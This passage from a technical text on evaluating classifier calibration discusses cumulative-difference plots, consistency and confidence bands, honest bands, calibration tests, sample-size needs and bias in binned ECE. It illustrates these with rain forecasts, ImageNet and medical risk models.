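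Calibration errors over a range of scores matter to anyone who acts on forecasts above some cut-off. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose Cutoff Calibration Error, a related measure that also assesses calibration over intervals of scores. They argue that ECE is useful for decisions but often impossible to estimate from data, that the distance to calibration can be estimated but is not useful for decisions, and that their measure is both useful and possible to estimate.

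Dividing either number by σ shows whether chance could explain it. For a calibrated classifier, the curve is a random walk. In large samples it behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, so the maximum deviation averages 1.25σ and the range 1.60σ. One calibrated classifier in twenty would have a maximum deviation above about 2.24σ, and one in twenty would have a range above about 2.50σ. The table gives the range, with its multiple of σ in brackets, for the three designs in Tygert's 2021 paper and for calibrated data.

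| Simulated data | 10,000 cases | 1,000 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread scores | 0.103 (25.3) | 0.120 (9.3) | 0.139 (3.4) |
| Mostly low scores | 0.178 (48.8) | 0.191 (16.5) | 0.189 (5.2) |
| Mostly high scores | 0.148 (36.1) | 0.145 (11.2) | 0.148 (3.6) |
| Calibrated | 0.004 (1.2) | 0.019 (1.6) | 0.035 (1.0) |

For the miscalibrated data, the range hardly depends on the sample size, while the multiple of σ grows roughly in proportion to √n. The range therefore measures how large the miscalibration is, and the multiple measures how strong the evidence for it is. *MCGrad* (2025), a paper on calibration within subgroups, notes that the same value of 0.05 could be 20σ for one model and 2σ for another.

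These thresholds are approximate in small samples. In *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, Tygert (2022) simulated 100,000 calibrated datasets at each of several sizes and found that the tests were conservative, meaning they raised too few false alarms. In *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023) suggest that Σ f(1 − f) should be at least 30 for the approximation to be acceptable. For the eight forecasts, this sum is 1.4.

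Tied scores need a convention, because the order of the tied cases affects the curve. In earlier papers, Tygert shuffles them at random, and the 2022 paper also includes a version with one point for each distinct score. That version suits Hallenbeck's 1920 rain table, if each forecast is treated as the midpoint of its range. The curve dips to −0.003 and then climbs to 0.032, since the forecasts of likely rain were too low. The curve's range of 0.035 is 0.87σ, well below the average under calibration, and Σ f(1 − f) is about 25. Chance could therefore explain the deviations across the whole table, not only those between 40% and 79%.

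### Experiments against binned ECE

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues compared their two numbers with binned ECE. They weighted each bin's gap by the width of the bin instead of the number of cases in it, so their ECE values can differ from those of the usual formula.

One experiment used simulated data, some calibrated and some miscalibrated, with 16 cases in every bin. Binned ECE stayed about the same as the sample grew and was similar for both kinds of data. With 16 cases in a bin, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.08 between the mean score and the observed frequency if the scores are evenly spread, and more data only adds more bins with gaps of that size. The cumulative metrics separated the two kinds of data easily, because they fell towards zero for the calibrated data and stayed well above zero for the miscalibrated data.

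Using 16 cases per bin puts binned ECE at a disadvantage. With 32,768 cases, it gives 2,048 bins, whereas the cube-root rule for binned bars would give 32 bins of about a thousand cases each, and the average gap due to chance would be about 0.01. The experiment illustrates the paper's theorem that binned ECE can reliably detect every kind of miscalibration only if the number of cases per bin grows without limit. It does not show that binned ECE fails when the bins are chosen sensibly.

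The tests on real images are more informative about practice. They applied ResNet18, a standard neural network, to the 1,281,167 training photographs of ImageNet. For the 1,300 photographs of one class, the night snake, binned ECE varied between roughly 0.1 and 0.4 as the number of bins changed. For all the photographs together, it stayed between about 0.051 and 0.058 with 8 to 1,024 equal-width bins, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues accept that it could be a decent measure for the full set. Their overall verdict that binned ECE is "largely unusable" is therefore too strong for large samples.

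The cumulative plot of the full collection also showed that the most confident third of the predictions were well calibrated, which was hard to see in the binned diagrams. The curve rose to 0.033 over the first two thirds of the plot and then levelled off at a confidence of about 0.97. The average slope of the rise was about 0.05, so below 0.97 the network's confidence was about five percentage points too low on average. The height of 0.033 is 112σ, which is overwhelming evidence of a fairly small miscalibration.

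### Costs of the cumulative plot

Slopes are harder to read than distances from a diagonal. A reliability diagram shows directly how often the event happens at a score of 0.3, but on a plot of cumulative differences, a reader has to locate 0.3 on the axis, estimate the slope there and add it to 0.3.

The horizontal axis shows rank, so scores that are close together on it may be far apart in value. Tygert prints the scores along one edge of the plot and the ranks along the other, but a range with few cases still gets little space. Sadatsafavi and Petkau fitted a model for the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack to only 500 patients, then tested it on 23,034 others. The cumulative curve was shaped like an upside-down U, which is typical of scores that are too extreme. It peaked at a predicted risk of 0.232, where the calibration curve crosses the diagonal. On average, the model overestimated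 the risk by 0.086 above that point and underestimated it by 0.004 below.

These figures imply that only about 6% of the patients had predicted risks above 0.232, so the most serious errors would occupy about 6% of the width of Tygert's plot. Sadatsafavi and Petkau instead place each patient on the horizontal axis by the share of the total variance, Σ f(1 − f), accumulated so far. This gives the high-risk patients a quarter of the width, but the slope no longer equals the average miscalibration.

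A calibrated classifier's curve behaves like a random walk, so it often drifts in one direction for a while and can look like a trend. Brownian motion spends at least nine tenths of its time on one side of zero about four times in ten. Tygert warns readers against seeing minor miscalibration where there is none, and advises them to trust only long, steep stretches. Picking out a suspicious stretch by eye also means choosing a bin after seeing the data. The threshold for the range allows for this search, because the range is the largest total error over all possible stretches.

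The summary numbers can be small even when the plot shows miscalibration. The three-score classifier that logistic recalibration wrongly showed as calibrated has average errors of +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. Its binned ECE with one bin per score is 0.133, but its range is only 0.067, because the errors change sign. More frequent sign changes make the range smaller. In one of Tygert's simulations, which used the same method to compare a subgroup of 3,300 cases with a whole population, the difference oscillated so much that neither number reached the 5% threshold. A short, steep stretch can also leave both numbers almost unchanged, as happened at the highest scores for ImageNet's photographs of sunglasses.

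Sadatsafavi and Petkau developed a more sensitive "bridge" test, which checks both whether the curve ends near zero and whether it strays from the straight line between its ends. In their simulations, it detected miscalibration more often than the maximum-deviation test in almost every setting, except when the scores were wrong only in their overall level. For the heart-attack model, the bridge test lowered the p-value from 0.0098 to below 0.001.

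Despite these drawbacks, the range is used in work on multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within subgroups as well as overall. *MCGrad* uses it, as does *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), which rejects ECE because ECE estimates depend on bins or kernels. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. Sadatsafavi and Petkau, who work on medical risk models and did not help invent the plot, recommend using the plot alongside ordinary calibration plots.

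## Error bars and confidence bands

The triangle on Tygert's cumulative plot shows how far the curve might deviate by chance. A reliability diagram has no such scale, so analysts add one of two kinds of bars or shaded bands. Consistency bars sit around the diagonal and show where the points would probably fall if the classifier were calibrated. Confidence intervals sit around the plotted points and show where the true calibration curve probably lies. A point inside its consistency bar is compatible with calibration, but it may be equally compatible with a true frequency far from the diagonal, and only a confidence interval shows how far.

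### Consistency bars

Bröcker and Smith introduced consistency bars to show how likely the plotted frequencies would be if the forecasts were reliable. Their method, consistency resampling, simulates a calibrated classifier with the same distribution of scores as the real one.

1. Draw n scores at random, with replacement, from the classifier's n scores.
2. For each drawn score f, draw an outcome that is 1 with probability f and 0 otherwise, as if the score were exactly right.
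3. Build a reliability diagram from the drawn scores and outcomes, binning them in the same way as the real data, and record the event frequency in each bin.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, for example 1,000.
5. In each bin, find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated frequencies and draw a bar between them. This gives a 90% consistency bar.

The bars do not depend on the observed outcomes. The first step is needed because a new sample would put different numbers of cases in each bin, with slightly different mean scores. The method works with any choice of bins.

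Suppose a bin has a fixed number of cases, 20, all with a score of 0.8. If the classifier is calibrated, the number of events follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 16. Its 5th percentile is 13 and its 95th is 19, so the bar runs from 0.65 to 0.95. An event frequency 15 percentage points below the score is therefore not unusual in a bin of this size. Because counts are whole numbers, the range from 13 to 19 has a probability of 96% rather than 90%. The chance of 12 or fewer events is 3.2%, and the chance of 20 is 1.2%.

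For the eight rain forecasts, the bars are so long that almost any outcome would fall within them. With two bins and the scores held fixed, the lower bin's bar runs from 0 to 0.5 and the upper bin's bar from 0.5 to 1. With eight bins, every bar covers the whole height of the diagram.

Bröcker and Smith also plot the same information on probability paper, where a scale marked in probabilities makes it easier to compare deviations numerically.

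### Intervals around the plotted points

The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard confidence interval for a frequency. If the event occurs in 13 of the 20 cases, the 90% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.82. The lower end is the probability at which 13 or more events would occur 5% of the time, and the upper end is the probability at which 13 or fewer would.

The interval contains 0.8, and the point at 0.65 lies within the consistency bar. Each of these facts implies the other when all the cases in a bin have the same score, because both rest on the same binomial calculation. But the interval also shows that the true probability could easily be 0.5, which would make the classifier badly miscalibrated.

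The plain bootstrap also gives intervals around the points. As Lane explains, it draws new datasets from the original cases with replacement, so each score keeps its observed outcome. Consistency resampling can instead pair a score with an outcome that never occurred in the data. The table compares 90% intervals for the bin of 20 cases at 0.8.

| Events observed | Consistency bar | Clopper–Pearson interval | Plain bootstrap |
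|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.44 to 0.82 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.86 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

When 13 of the 20 cases in a bin are events, the bootstrap interval is close to the Clopper–Pearson interval. When all 20 are events, the bootstrap interval has no width, because every resample contains only events. This interval is too narrow, since a true probability of 0.9 would produce 20 events out of 20 about 12% of the time. Small bins near 0 and 1 often have this problem.

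*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) generalizes consistency resampling by letting the analyst draw the outcomes from any assumed calibration curve. Drawing them from the diagonal gives consistency bars. The analyst can also build confidence bands by drawing the outcomes from a curve fitted to the data, which shows how much that curve would vary from sample to sample.

### One bin or the whole diagram

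Bars like these are pointwise, so their stated probability applies to each bin separately. *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (2020) draws 95% consistency bars on the diagonal and rejects perfect reliability at that level if the data fall outside them. This test is correct for one bin chosen in advance, but with ten bins, a calibrated classifier has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one point outside its bar.

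A simultaneous band contains the whole curve with the stated probability. To limit the chance of any false alarm across ten bins to 5%, each bar would need a confidence level of about 99.5%, making it about 43% longer than a 95% bar. Simultaneous bands are better for claims about a whole diagram, and pointwise bars are better for questions about one score, such as whether a doctor can trust a predicted risk of 10%.

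Another solution is to keep the pointwise bands for reading the plot and run a single test for the whole curve. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* describes a test based on MCB, the miscalibration part of the Brier score. The analyst computes MCB for the real data and for each of m resamples in which the forecasts are calibrated. If r of the resampled values are no larger than the real one, the p-value is 1 − r/(m + 1). With m = 999 and r = 960, the p-value is 0.04. MCB is biased upward in small samples, but the resampled values have the same bias, so the comparison allows for it.

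### Bands for isotonic curves

Dimitriadis and colleagues add consistency and confidence bands to their CORP diagram, which plots an isotonic regression curve. Their resampling method refits the curve to simulated outcomes in each round and takes percentiles of its height at each score. They simulate the outcomes using the original scores as probabilities for consistency bands, and the fitted curve's values for confidence bands.

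For large datasets, where resampling is slow, the bands can come from formulas for how the error of an isotonic curve behaves as the sample grows. If the classifier gives only a few distinct scores, the error follows a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. If the scores are continuous, it follows Chernoff's distribution, which describes where a random walk minus a parabola reaches its highest point. For a calibrated classifier with 1,000 evenly spread scores, the formula for continuous scores gives a 90% consistency band of about 0.085 on either side of the diagonal at a score of 0.5, almost the same as the binomial range for a bin of 100 cases.

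The software chooses between the methods automatically. For consistency bands, it resamples if there are at most 1,000 cases, or at most 5,000 cases with no more than 50 for each distinct score. Otherwise it uses the formulas. For confidence bands, it always resamples, because the formulas require a true curve that rises everywhere.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the 90% bands on 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. They report that coverage was generally accurate or slightly conservative, especially in large samples, and that simulations modelled on real datasets gave similar results. The true curve was the diagonal in all the main simulations. This is the right test for consistency bands, but a confidence band also has to work when the classifier is miscalibrated.

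Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues argue that resampling is theoretically inconsistent for isotonic regression, so its intervals may not become correct as the data grow. This happens because the fitted curve is a series of steps, while the true curve usually slopes. With continuous scores, the steps are about as wide as the range of scores over which the method averages, so they affect the resampled curves at any sample size.

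The objection applies to confidence bands, which use outcomes drawn from the fitted steps. It doesn't apply to consistency bands, which use outcomes drawn from the diagonal, the curve a calibrated classifier would have. It also doesn't apply to confidence bands when there are a few well-separated scores and the true curve is rising, because with enough data the fitted curve equals the event frequency at each score. The doubt is greatest for confidence bands with continuous scores, which machine-learning classifiers usually produce.

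### Honest bands

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues construct a confidence band without resampling by combining Clopper–Pearson limits from blocks of neighbouring cases. They assume only that the outcomes are independent and that the true calibration curve never decreases.

Suppose a block of 100 neighbouring cases has scores from 0.20 to 0.30, and the event happens in 40 of them. Because the curve never falls, μ(0.20) is the smallest true probability in the block, so the block should produce at least as many events, on average, as 100 cases that all had probability μ(0.20). The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 40 events in 100 cases runs from 0.30 to 0.50. If μ(0.20) were above 0.50, a count as low as 40 would be very unlikely, so 0.50 is an upper limit for μ(0.20) and for μ at every lower score. By the same argument, 0.30 is a lower limit for μ(0.30) and for μ at every higher score.

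The band uses every possible block.

1. List all blocks of neighbouring scores. If there are N distinct scores, there are N(N + 1)/2 blocks.
2. For each block, compute an upper and a lower Clopper–Pearson limit. Each limit may fail with probability at most δ = α/(N² + N), where 1 − α is the confidence level of the whole band.
3. At each score x, set the top of the band to the smallest upper limit from any block that starts at x or higher. Set the bottom to the largest lower limit from any block that ends at x or lower.

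There are N² + N limits, so the chance that any fails is at most (N² + N) · δ = α. When none fails, the whole true curve lies inside the band. A 95% band therefore contains the entire curve with probability at least 95%, for any sample size and any curve that never falls.

Statisticians call a band "honest" when its coverage holds across a class of possible curves. *Adaptive confidence bands for a continuous treatment effect curve under shape constraints* (2026) explains that without honesty, for every sample size there is some curve in the class for which coverage fails, and an analyst cannot know whether that curve is the true one. The band by Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues meets a stricter standard than honesty, since its guarantee involves no large-sample approximation.

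The guarantee makes the band wide. With 5,000 distinct scores, each limit can have only a two-in-a-billion chance of failing, so it lies about 5.9 standard errors from the observed frequency, compared with 2 for an ordinary 95% interval. For the eight rain forecasts, the 95% band for the true chance of rain runs from 0 to 0.89 at a score of 0.1.

The upper and lower limits can also cross, which is evidence that the true curve decreases somewhere. For plotting, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues use a version that widens the band wherever necessary to include the isotonic curve. The preprint's formula (6) for this version appears to contain a misprint. It defines the upper edge as the larger of the isotonic curve and the raw lower limit, but the isotonic curve normally lies above that limit, so it would itself be the top of the band. The formula should use the raw upper limit, as Delong,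 Gatti and Wüthrich (2025) do in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family*.

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues say the band needs at least 5,000 observations to be sensibly narrow. With 5,000, it still covers about a third of the vertical axis at a score of 0.5, by a rough calculation for a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores. The band is narrower near 0 and 1, because outcomes vary less there, and also wherever the true curve is flat. Its width shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2) in flat regions and n^(−1/3) on slopes, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of observations.

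Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting, using five curve shapes and sample sizes from 512 to 32,768. When the true curve never decreased, the 95% band contained it at more than 99.8% of scores on average, and in most settings at every score in every dataset. Averaging over scores is an easier test than requiring the band to contain the whole curve, but coverage this high suggests that a narrower band might have been enough.

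The calibration belt is an older confidence band that assumes a formula for the calibration curve. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes it as a band around a fitted polynomial curve. On one external dataset, the 95% belt lay below the diagonal for predicted probabilities above 0.42, and the 80% belt for those above 0.37, so the model overestimated the higher risks.

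Calibration belts can be narrow, but they depend on the formula assumed for the calibration curve. In simulations by Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, belts rarely reached their stated coverage unless the true curve was diagonal or S-shaped, and coverage was worse for curves with kinks or jumps.

### Testing for calibration

A simultaneous band also gives a test of calibration, since the hypothesis of perfect calibration fails if the diagonal leaves the band anywhere. Medical statisticians more often use a test that Hosmer and Lemeshow published in 1980. It groups the cases into bins, usually ten, and computes

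H = Σ_b n_b · (ȳ_b − f̄_b)² / (f̄_b(1 − f̄_b))

where the symbols mean the same as in the formula for binned ECE. Each term compares a squared gap with the size that chance would produce. For a calibrated model on new data, H averages about 10 with ten bins and exceeds 18.3 one time in twenty.

The test result also depends on the choice of bins. For the eight rain forecasts, H is 0 with two bins, 1.1 with four and 4.6 with eight. None of these values is close to the rejection threshold, but with more data, changing the bins can change whether the test rejects.

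Large samples cause a different problem. Suppose a model's scores are all near 0.5 and all one percentage point too high, which would hardly matter for most purposes. This error adds about n/2,500 to H. With 1,000 cases it adds 0.4, which is too little for the test to detect. With a million cases it adds 400, and the test rejects the model with near certainty. A rejection from a sample that large shows only that the model is not perfectly calibrated, which is true of almost every model.

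In the birth-weight study by Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three of their models with p-values of essentially zero, but the 95% honest bands distinguished between the models.

- The model that sorted weeks of gestation into four categories had a band that included the diagonal everywhere. At a predicted risk of 5%, the true risk was between 4.6% and 6.7%.
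- The model that treated weeks of gestation as a continuous variable was miscalibrated for predictions above 20%, and also at the low predictions where its curve falls and the limits of its band cross.
- A model with a different link function, the cauchit, was miscalibrated for predictions below 10%, the range that probably matters most to doctors. Its band was wide between 5% and 20% because few predictions fell there.

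The results for the four-category model are consistent with each other, because a test that pools hundreds of thousands of births can detect a tiny error that a conservative confidence band can neither confirm nor exclude. The band also gives an upper limit on how large the error could be.

That limit lets the analyst make miscalibration the null hypothesis. In the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the null hypothesis is calibration, which stands unless the data contradict it, so a poorly calibrated model can pass simply because the sample is too small. The inverted test's null hypothesis is that the true curve is more than ε from the diagonal at some score, with ε chosen in advance. The analyst rejects this hypothesis, and concludes that the model is calibrated to within ε, only if the entire band lies within ε of the diagonal. With a 95% band, the chance of reaching that conclusion wrongly is at most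 5%.

At a predicted risk of 5%, the band for the four-category model extends at most 1.7 percentage points from the diagonal, so the data support calibration to within two points at that score. More data make an inverted test easier for a good model to pass, but make the Hosmer–Lemeshow test harder to pass. The inverted test still needs a lot of data, since the band from 5,000 evenly spread scores is too wide to support even an ε of 0.1 across the whole range. The choice of ε also depends on how the model is used, since an error of two points matters far more at a risk of 3% than at 50%.

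### Counts, amounts and prediction intervals

The argument from blocks also works for outcomes other than 0 and 1, as long as their totals tend to rise when their means rise and the distribution of those totals is known. Delong and colleagues use this to extend the honest band to the exponential dispersion family, which includes the binomial, Poisson, negative binomial, gamma and normal distributions. An insurer could use the Poisson version to check predicted numbers of claims. Calibrated pricing prevents one group of customers from systematically subsidizing another.

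For some of these distributions, the analyst also needs a value for the dispersion, which measures how much outcomes vary around their mean. Delong and colleagues stress that the tests depend on a suitable estimate of it. They also point out that using more blocks gives more chances of a tight limit but requires each limit to be more cautious, so no choice of blocks is best in general.

For normal outcomes, their band is narrower than an earlier one by Yang and Barber, and Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues prove the same for yes-or-no outcomes. Yang and Barber's limits depend on the size of a block but not on how variable its outcomes are. For a block of 1,000 cases with 50 events, in a sample with 1,000 distinct scores, their upper limit is about 0.14, while the Clopper–Pearson limit is just under 0.10. However, if the true curve falls, Yang and Barber's band still covers the best nondecreasing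 approximation to it.

In *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, LeDuc (2026) builds bands for reliability diagrams that check prediction intervals. A forecast's 50% interval lies inside its 75% interval, so each outcome falls either in exactly one ring between neighbouring intervals or outside them all. LeDuc counts the outcomes in each ring and uses Bayesian statistics to turn the counts into a band for the whole coverage curve.

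The same calculation can test whether a system is calibrated within a tolerance. LeDuc simulated a system that tracks a weight on a spring but leaves out a nonlinear force in the spring. When the force was moderate, the test for exact calibration found strong evidence of miscalibration in 9% of trials with 20 observations, 64% with 200 and 98% with 2,000. When there was no such force, it raised one false alarm in 1,000 trials with 20 observations and none with more. A version that allowed an error of up to five percentage points at 50% coverage, and less towards 0% and 100%, accepted the system when the force was weak. With few observations, these results depend on the prior, the distribution the analyst assumes before seeing the data, so LeDuc advises reporting it.

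### Data that are not independent

The intervals and bands described so far treat the cases as independent, or nearly so, but weather on nearby days is often correlated. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is calibrated, but if rain comes in long spells, the frequency in any one season may be far from 30%. Bars computed for independent days would be too short.

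Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, measured how correlation affects consistency bars on diagrams that check forecast quantiles, such as the wind speed that a forecaster expects to be exceeded half the time. They simulated 1,000 series of 400 reliable forecasts with correlated neighbouring values. When the correlation decayed steadily, 90% consistency bars that assumed independence contained the observed proportion only 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the quantile. When the correlation also rose and fell in a 12-step cycle, the figure was 45% to 60%.

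The shortfall depends on how much the correlation reduces the information in the data. In the series with steadily fading correlation, the variance of the observed proportion at the median is about 4.8 times what it would be for independent values. The 400 forecasts therefore carry about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the bars need to be about 2.2 times as long.

Pinson and colleagues replace independent resampling with surrogate series, which are random but have the same correlation over time as the data.

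1. Convert each observation to its position in the forecast distribution, and rescale these positions so that they follow a normal distribution.
2. Estimate the spectrum of the resulting series, which describes how strongly it varies at each frequency.
3. Generate random series with that spectrum.
4. Compute the observed proportions for each random series and take percentiles, as in ordinary consistency resampling.

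With reasonable settings, the resulting 90% bars had 87% to 91% coverage in both sets of simulations. The analyst has to choose how many time steps of correlation to include. Including too few makes the bars too short, though the effect is modest compared with that of ignoring correlation altogether.

Correcting the bars for correlation changed the conclusions for real 42-hour-ahead forecasts of wind power in western Denmark. Pinson and colleagues examined three periods, and forecasts from two of them looked unreliable by eye. With the corrected bars, only one of those two showed significant deviations, for quantiles between 0.1 and 0.55. The period with the most forecasts, 800 compared with 600 in the others, had the longest bars because its correlation was stronger.

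Correlation between forecasts may be a smaller problem for yes-or-no events. Pinson and colleagues suggest that days with similar forecast probabilities may be scattered thinly over the period, which weakens the correlation within each bin, but they still advise checking for it. The time between issuing a forecast and learning the outcome also matters. A forecaster who issues tomorrow's probability already knows today's outcome, and if they make full use of that knowledge, the errors y − f are uncorrelated from one day to the next, even if the weather is not. With hourly forecasts for 42 hours ahead, dozens of forecasts are outstanding at once, and a single unexpected storm can cause errors in many of them.

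A simple remedy is to use only cases that are far apart in time, as LeDuc did by taking observations 100 time steps apart. This discards data, and would leave few of the 92 consecutive days at Niamey. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that the bands on their diagrams, including those for Niamey, assume that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

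## How much data a diagram needs

The more independent cases a bin holds, the shorter the interval around its point. An analyst can therefore start from the precision the diagram should have and work back to the number of cases. If the event's true frequency in a bin is p, the observed frequency among n_b cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n_b), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a margin of error d, the bin needs

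n_b = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

cases. At a true frequency of 0.8, a margin of ±0.05 takes about 246 cases and a margin of ±0.02 takes about 1,537. At 0.5, where outcomes vary most, the numbers rise to 385 and 2,401. Fewer cases give the same margin near 0 and 1, but the margin usually has to be smaller there. Knowing a risk of 3% to within five points is of little use, and ±0.01 takes about 1,100 cases.

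### Where the scores fall

The number of cases a whole diagram needs depends on the bins that fill most slowly. If the scores are evenly spread over ten equal-width bins, the two middle bins need about 380 cases each for a margin of ±0.05, so the diagram needs about 3,800 cases in total.

Neural networks rarely produce evenly spread scores. Roelofs and colleagues fitted score distributions to the top-class confidence of ten image classifiers and found most of them heavily skewed towards 1. The skew was strongest for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which the networks usually classify correctly and with high confidence. One of their illustrative distributions, a beta distribution with parameters 2.8 and 0.05, has about 95% of its scores above 0.9 and only 0.2% between 0.4 and 0.5. With 10,000 test cases, the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 would hold about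 23, and its margin of error would be about ±0.20. Reducing that margin to ±0.05 would take nearly 170,000 cases.

Equal-count bins don't solve this problem. The lowest of ten such bins would contain every score below 0.9 and some above it, so a single point would cover most of the diagram's width.

When outcomes are expensive to obtain, it helps to use the scores to choose which cases to label. The calibration curve gives the probability of the event among cases with the same score, so labelling extra cases between 0.4 and 0.5 does not distort the curve there. The analyst must weight each bin by its original share of cases when computing binned ECE, and the range must contain enough unlabelled cases.

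### Why binned ECE is too high

A nearly empty bin adds little to binned ECE, because the formula weights each bin by its share of the cases. In small samples, however, chance deviations above and below the diagonal both increase binned ECE, because it averages absolute gaps.

The size of this bias is easy to derive for a perfectly calibrated classifier. In a bin with n_b cases and scores near f, the gap between event frequency and mean score is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(f(1 − f)/n_b). The absolute value of a normal error averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, of its standard deviation. With m bins of n/m cases each, the expected result is therefore

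ECE ≈ 0.80 · (average of √(f(1 − f))) · √(m/n)

For evenly spread scores, the average in brackets is π/8, about 0.39, so the expected ECE is about 0.31 · √(m/n). With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE of about 0.10 on 100 cases, 0.03 on 1,000 and 0.01 on 10,000. Published values from test sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

With only eight rain forecasts, we can calculate the expected value exactly by going through every possible set of outcomes for a calibrated forecaster who gave the same scores.

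| Number of bins | Binned ECE of the eight forecasts | Average for a calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

For any number of bins, the forecaster's ECE is lower than the average ECE of a calibrated forecaster, so even a value as high as 0.30 is not evidence of miscalibration.

The bias shrinks when the true miscalibration is large, because chance then seldom moves a point across the diagonal. With 1,000 cases spread evenly over ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.055 if every bin has a true gap of 0.05, but 0.03 instead of 0 if the classifier is calibrated. Roelofs and colleagues also found in simulations that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

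Sampling noise can even make a miscalibrated classifier look better calibrated than a perfectly calibrated one. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) constructs an example in which the miscalibrated classifier's binned error, measured with squared gaps, is lower on average. Over part of the range, the true probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than that classifier's scores. Outcomes vary less when their probabilities are near 0 or 1, and in this example the reduced noise lowers the binned error more than the miscalibration raises it.

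### Corrections and how well they work

With squared gaps, the bias has a simple form that an analyst can subtract. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the event frequency. Meteorologists proposed estimating that variance and removing it, and Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analysed the result:

squared error = Σ_b (n_b/n) · [ (ȳ_b − f̄_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1) ]

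If the event happens in 13 of 20 cases with a score of 0.8, the squared gap is 0.0225 and the correction is 0.0120, so the corrected value is 0.0105. If it happens in 16, the gap is 0 and the corrected value is −0.0084. Negative values are needed to offset the positive values that chance produces in other bins. The total can also be negative, as it is for the eight forecasts with two bins (−0.0625). A negative total is a sign that the data contain no detectable miscalibration.

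The correction matters more as the number of bins grows. In the uncorrected estimate, the variances of all the bins add up, giving a bias of order m/n. After the correction, only random errors remain, and these partly cancel across bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value grows in proportion to m without the correction and to √m with it, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 bins, m is 100 and √m is 10. The proof covers classifiers that give only m distinct scores, none of them too rare.

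They tested the correction on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network whose outputs they had reduced to 10 or 100 values per class. They drew smaller samples from these images 1,000 times and compared each sample's estimate with the value for the whole set. The corrected estimates were closer to that value than the uncorrected ones, especially with few images or many bins.

Roelofs and colleagues ran a harder test by simulating data from curves fitted to real networks, so they knew the true error. They compared the correction, using 15 bins, with their monotone sweep, which increases the number of equal-count bins until the event frequencies no longer rise from bin to bin. Averaged over networks and sample sizes, the sweep had about 30% less bias. But when they made the simulated networks perfectly calibrated, the correction had much less bias, because the sweep still averages gaps without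 subtracting the part due to chance. The sweep is therefore better for a network that has not been recalibrated, and the correction is better for one that is probably close to calibrated. Both had less bias than the usual 15 equal-width bins.

Testing an estimate only on calibrated data is not enough, because an estimate that always returned zero would have no bias there. In the same study, a kernel-based estimate had the least bias of all for perfectly calibrated networks but by far the most for realistic ones.

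Intervals around binned ECE need care for the same reason. The plain bootstrap adds new sampling noise to the noise already in the data. For a calibrated classifier with 1,000 evenly spread scores and ten bins, the observed ECE averages 0.03 and the bootstrap values average about 0.045. An interval built from the bootstrap percentiles will almost never include the true value of 0. Consistency resampling reproduces the upward bias, as it does for MCB, so it gives a fairer comparison for the observed ECE.

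Detecting small calibration errors takes a large sample even with a good method. In simulations with evenly spread scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a calibration error of 2% reliably. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Because their simulated curves never crossed the diagonal, a test of whether the scores are too high overall would have an 80% chance of detecting the same 2% error with roughly 3,900 cases. That test would miss errors that cancel between low and high scores, so the smaller sample is enough only when something about the curve is known in advance.

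### What no sample size can settle

Without assumptions about the curve, no amount of data can show that a classifier with continuous scores is calibrated. Suppose someone divides the scale from 0 to 1 into a billion tiny cells and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether the event's true probability there is 0.1 above or 0.1 below the score. Almost every score is then wrong by 0.1.

With 1,000 cases, the chance that two fall in the same cell is about one in 2,000. If none do, each case's cell was equally likely to be high or low, so its outcome behaves exactly as if the score were right. A million cases would not help, because the same error could go undetected in a curve with more cells. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, for any sample size, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will miss a calibration error of 0.1 at least 95% of the time on some continuous curves.

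Binning does not avoid this problem. For any set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49, because the classifier's scores are far too low in half of each bin and far too high in the other half. They also looked for hidden error in a real network, recalibrated with an S-shaped curve, using 25,000 ImageNet photographs. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins, though chance may account for part of the increase.

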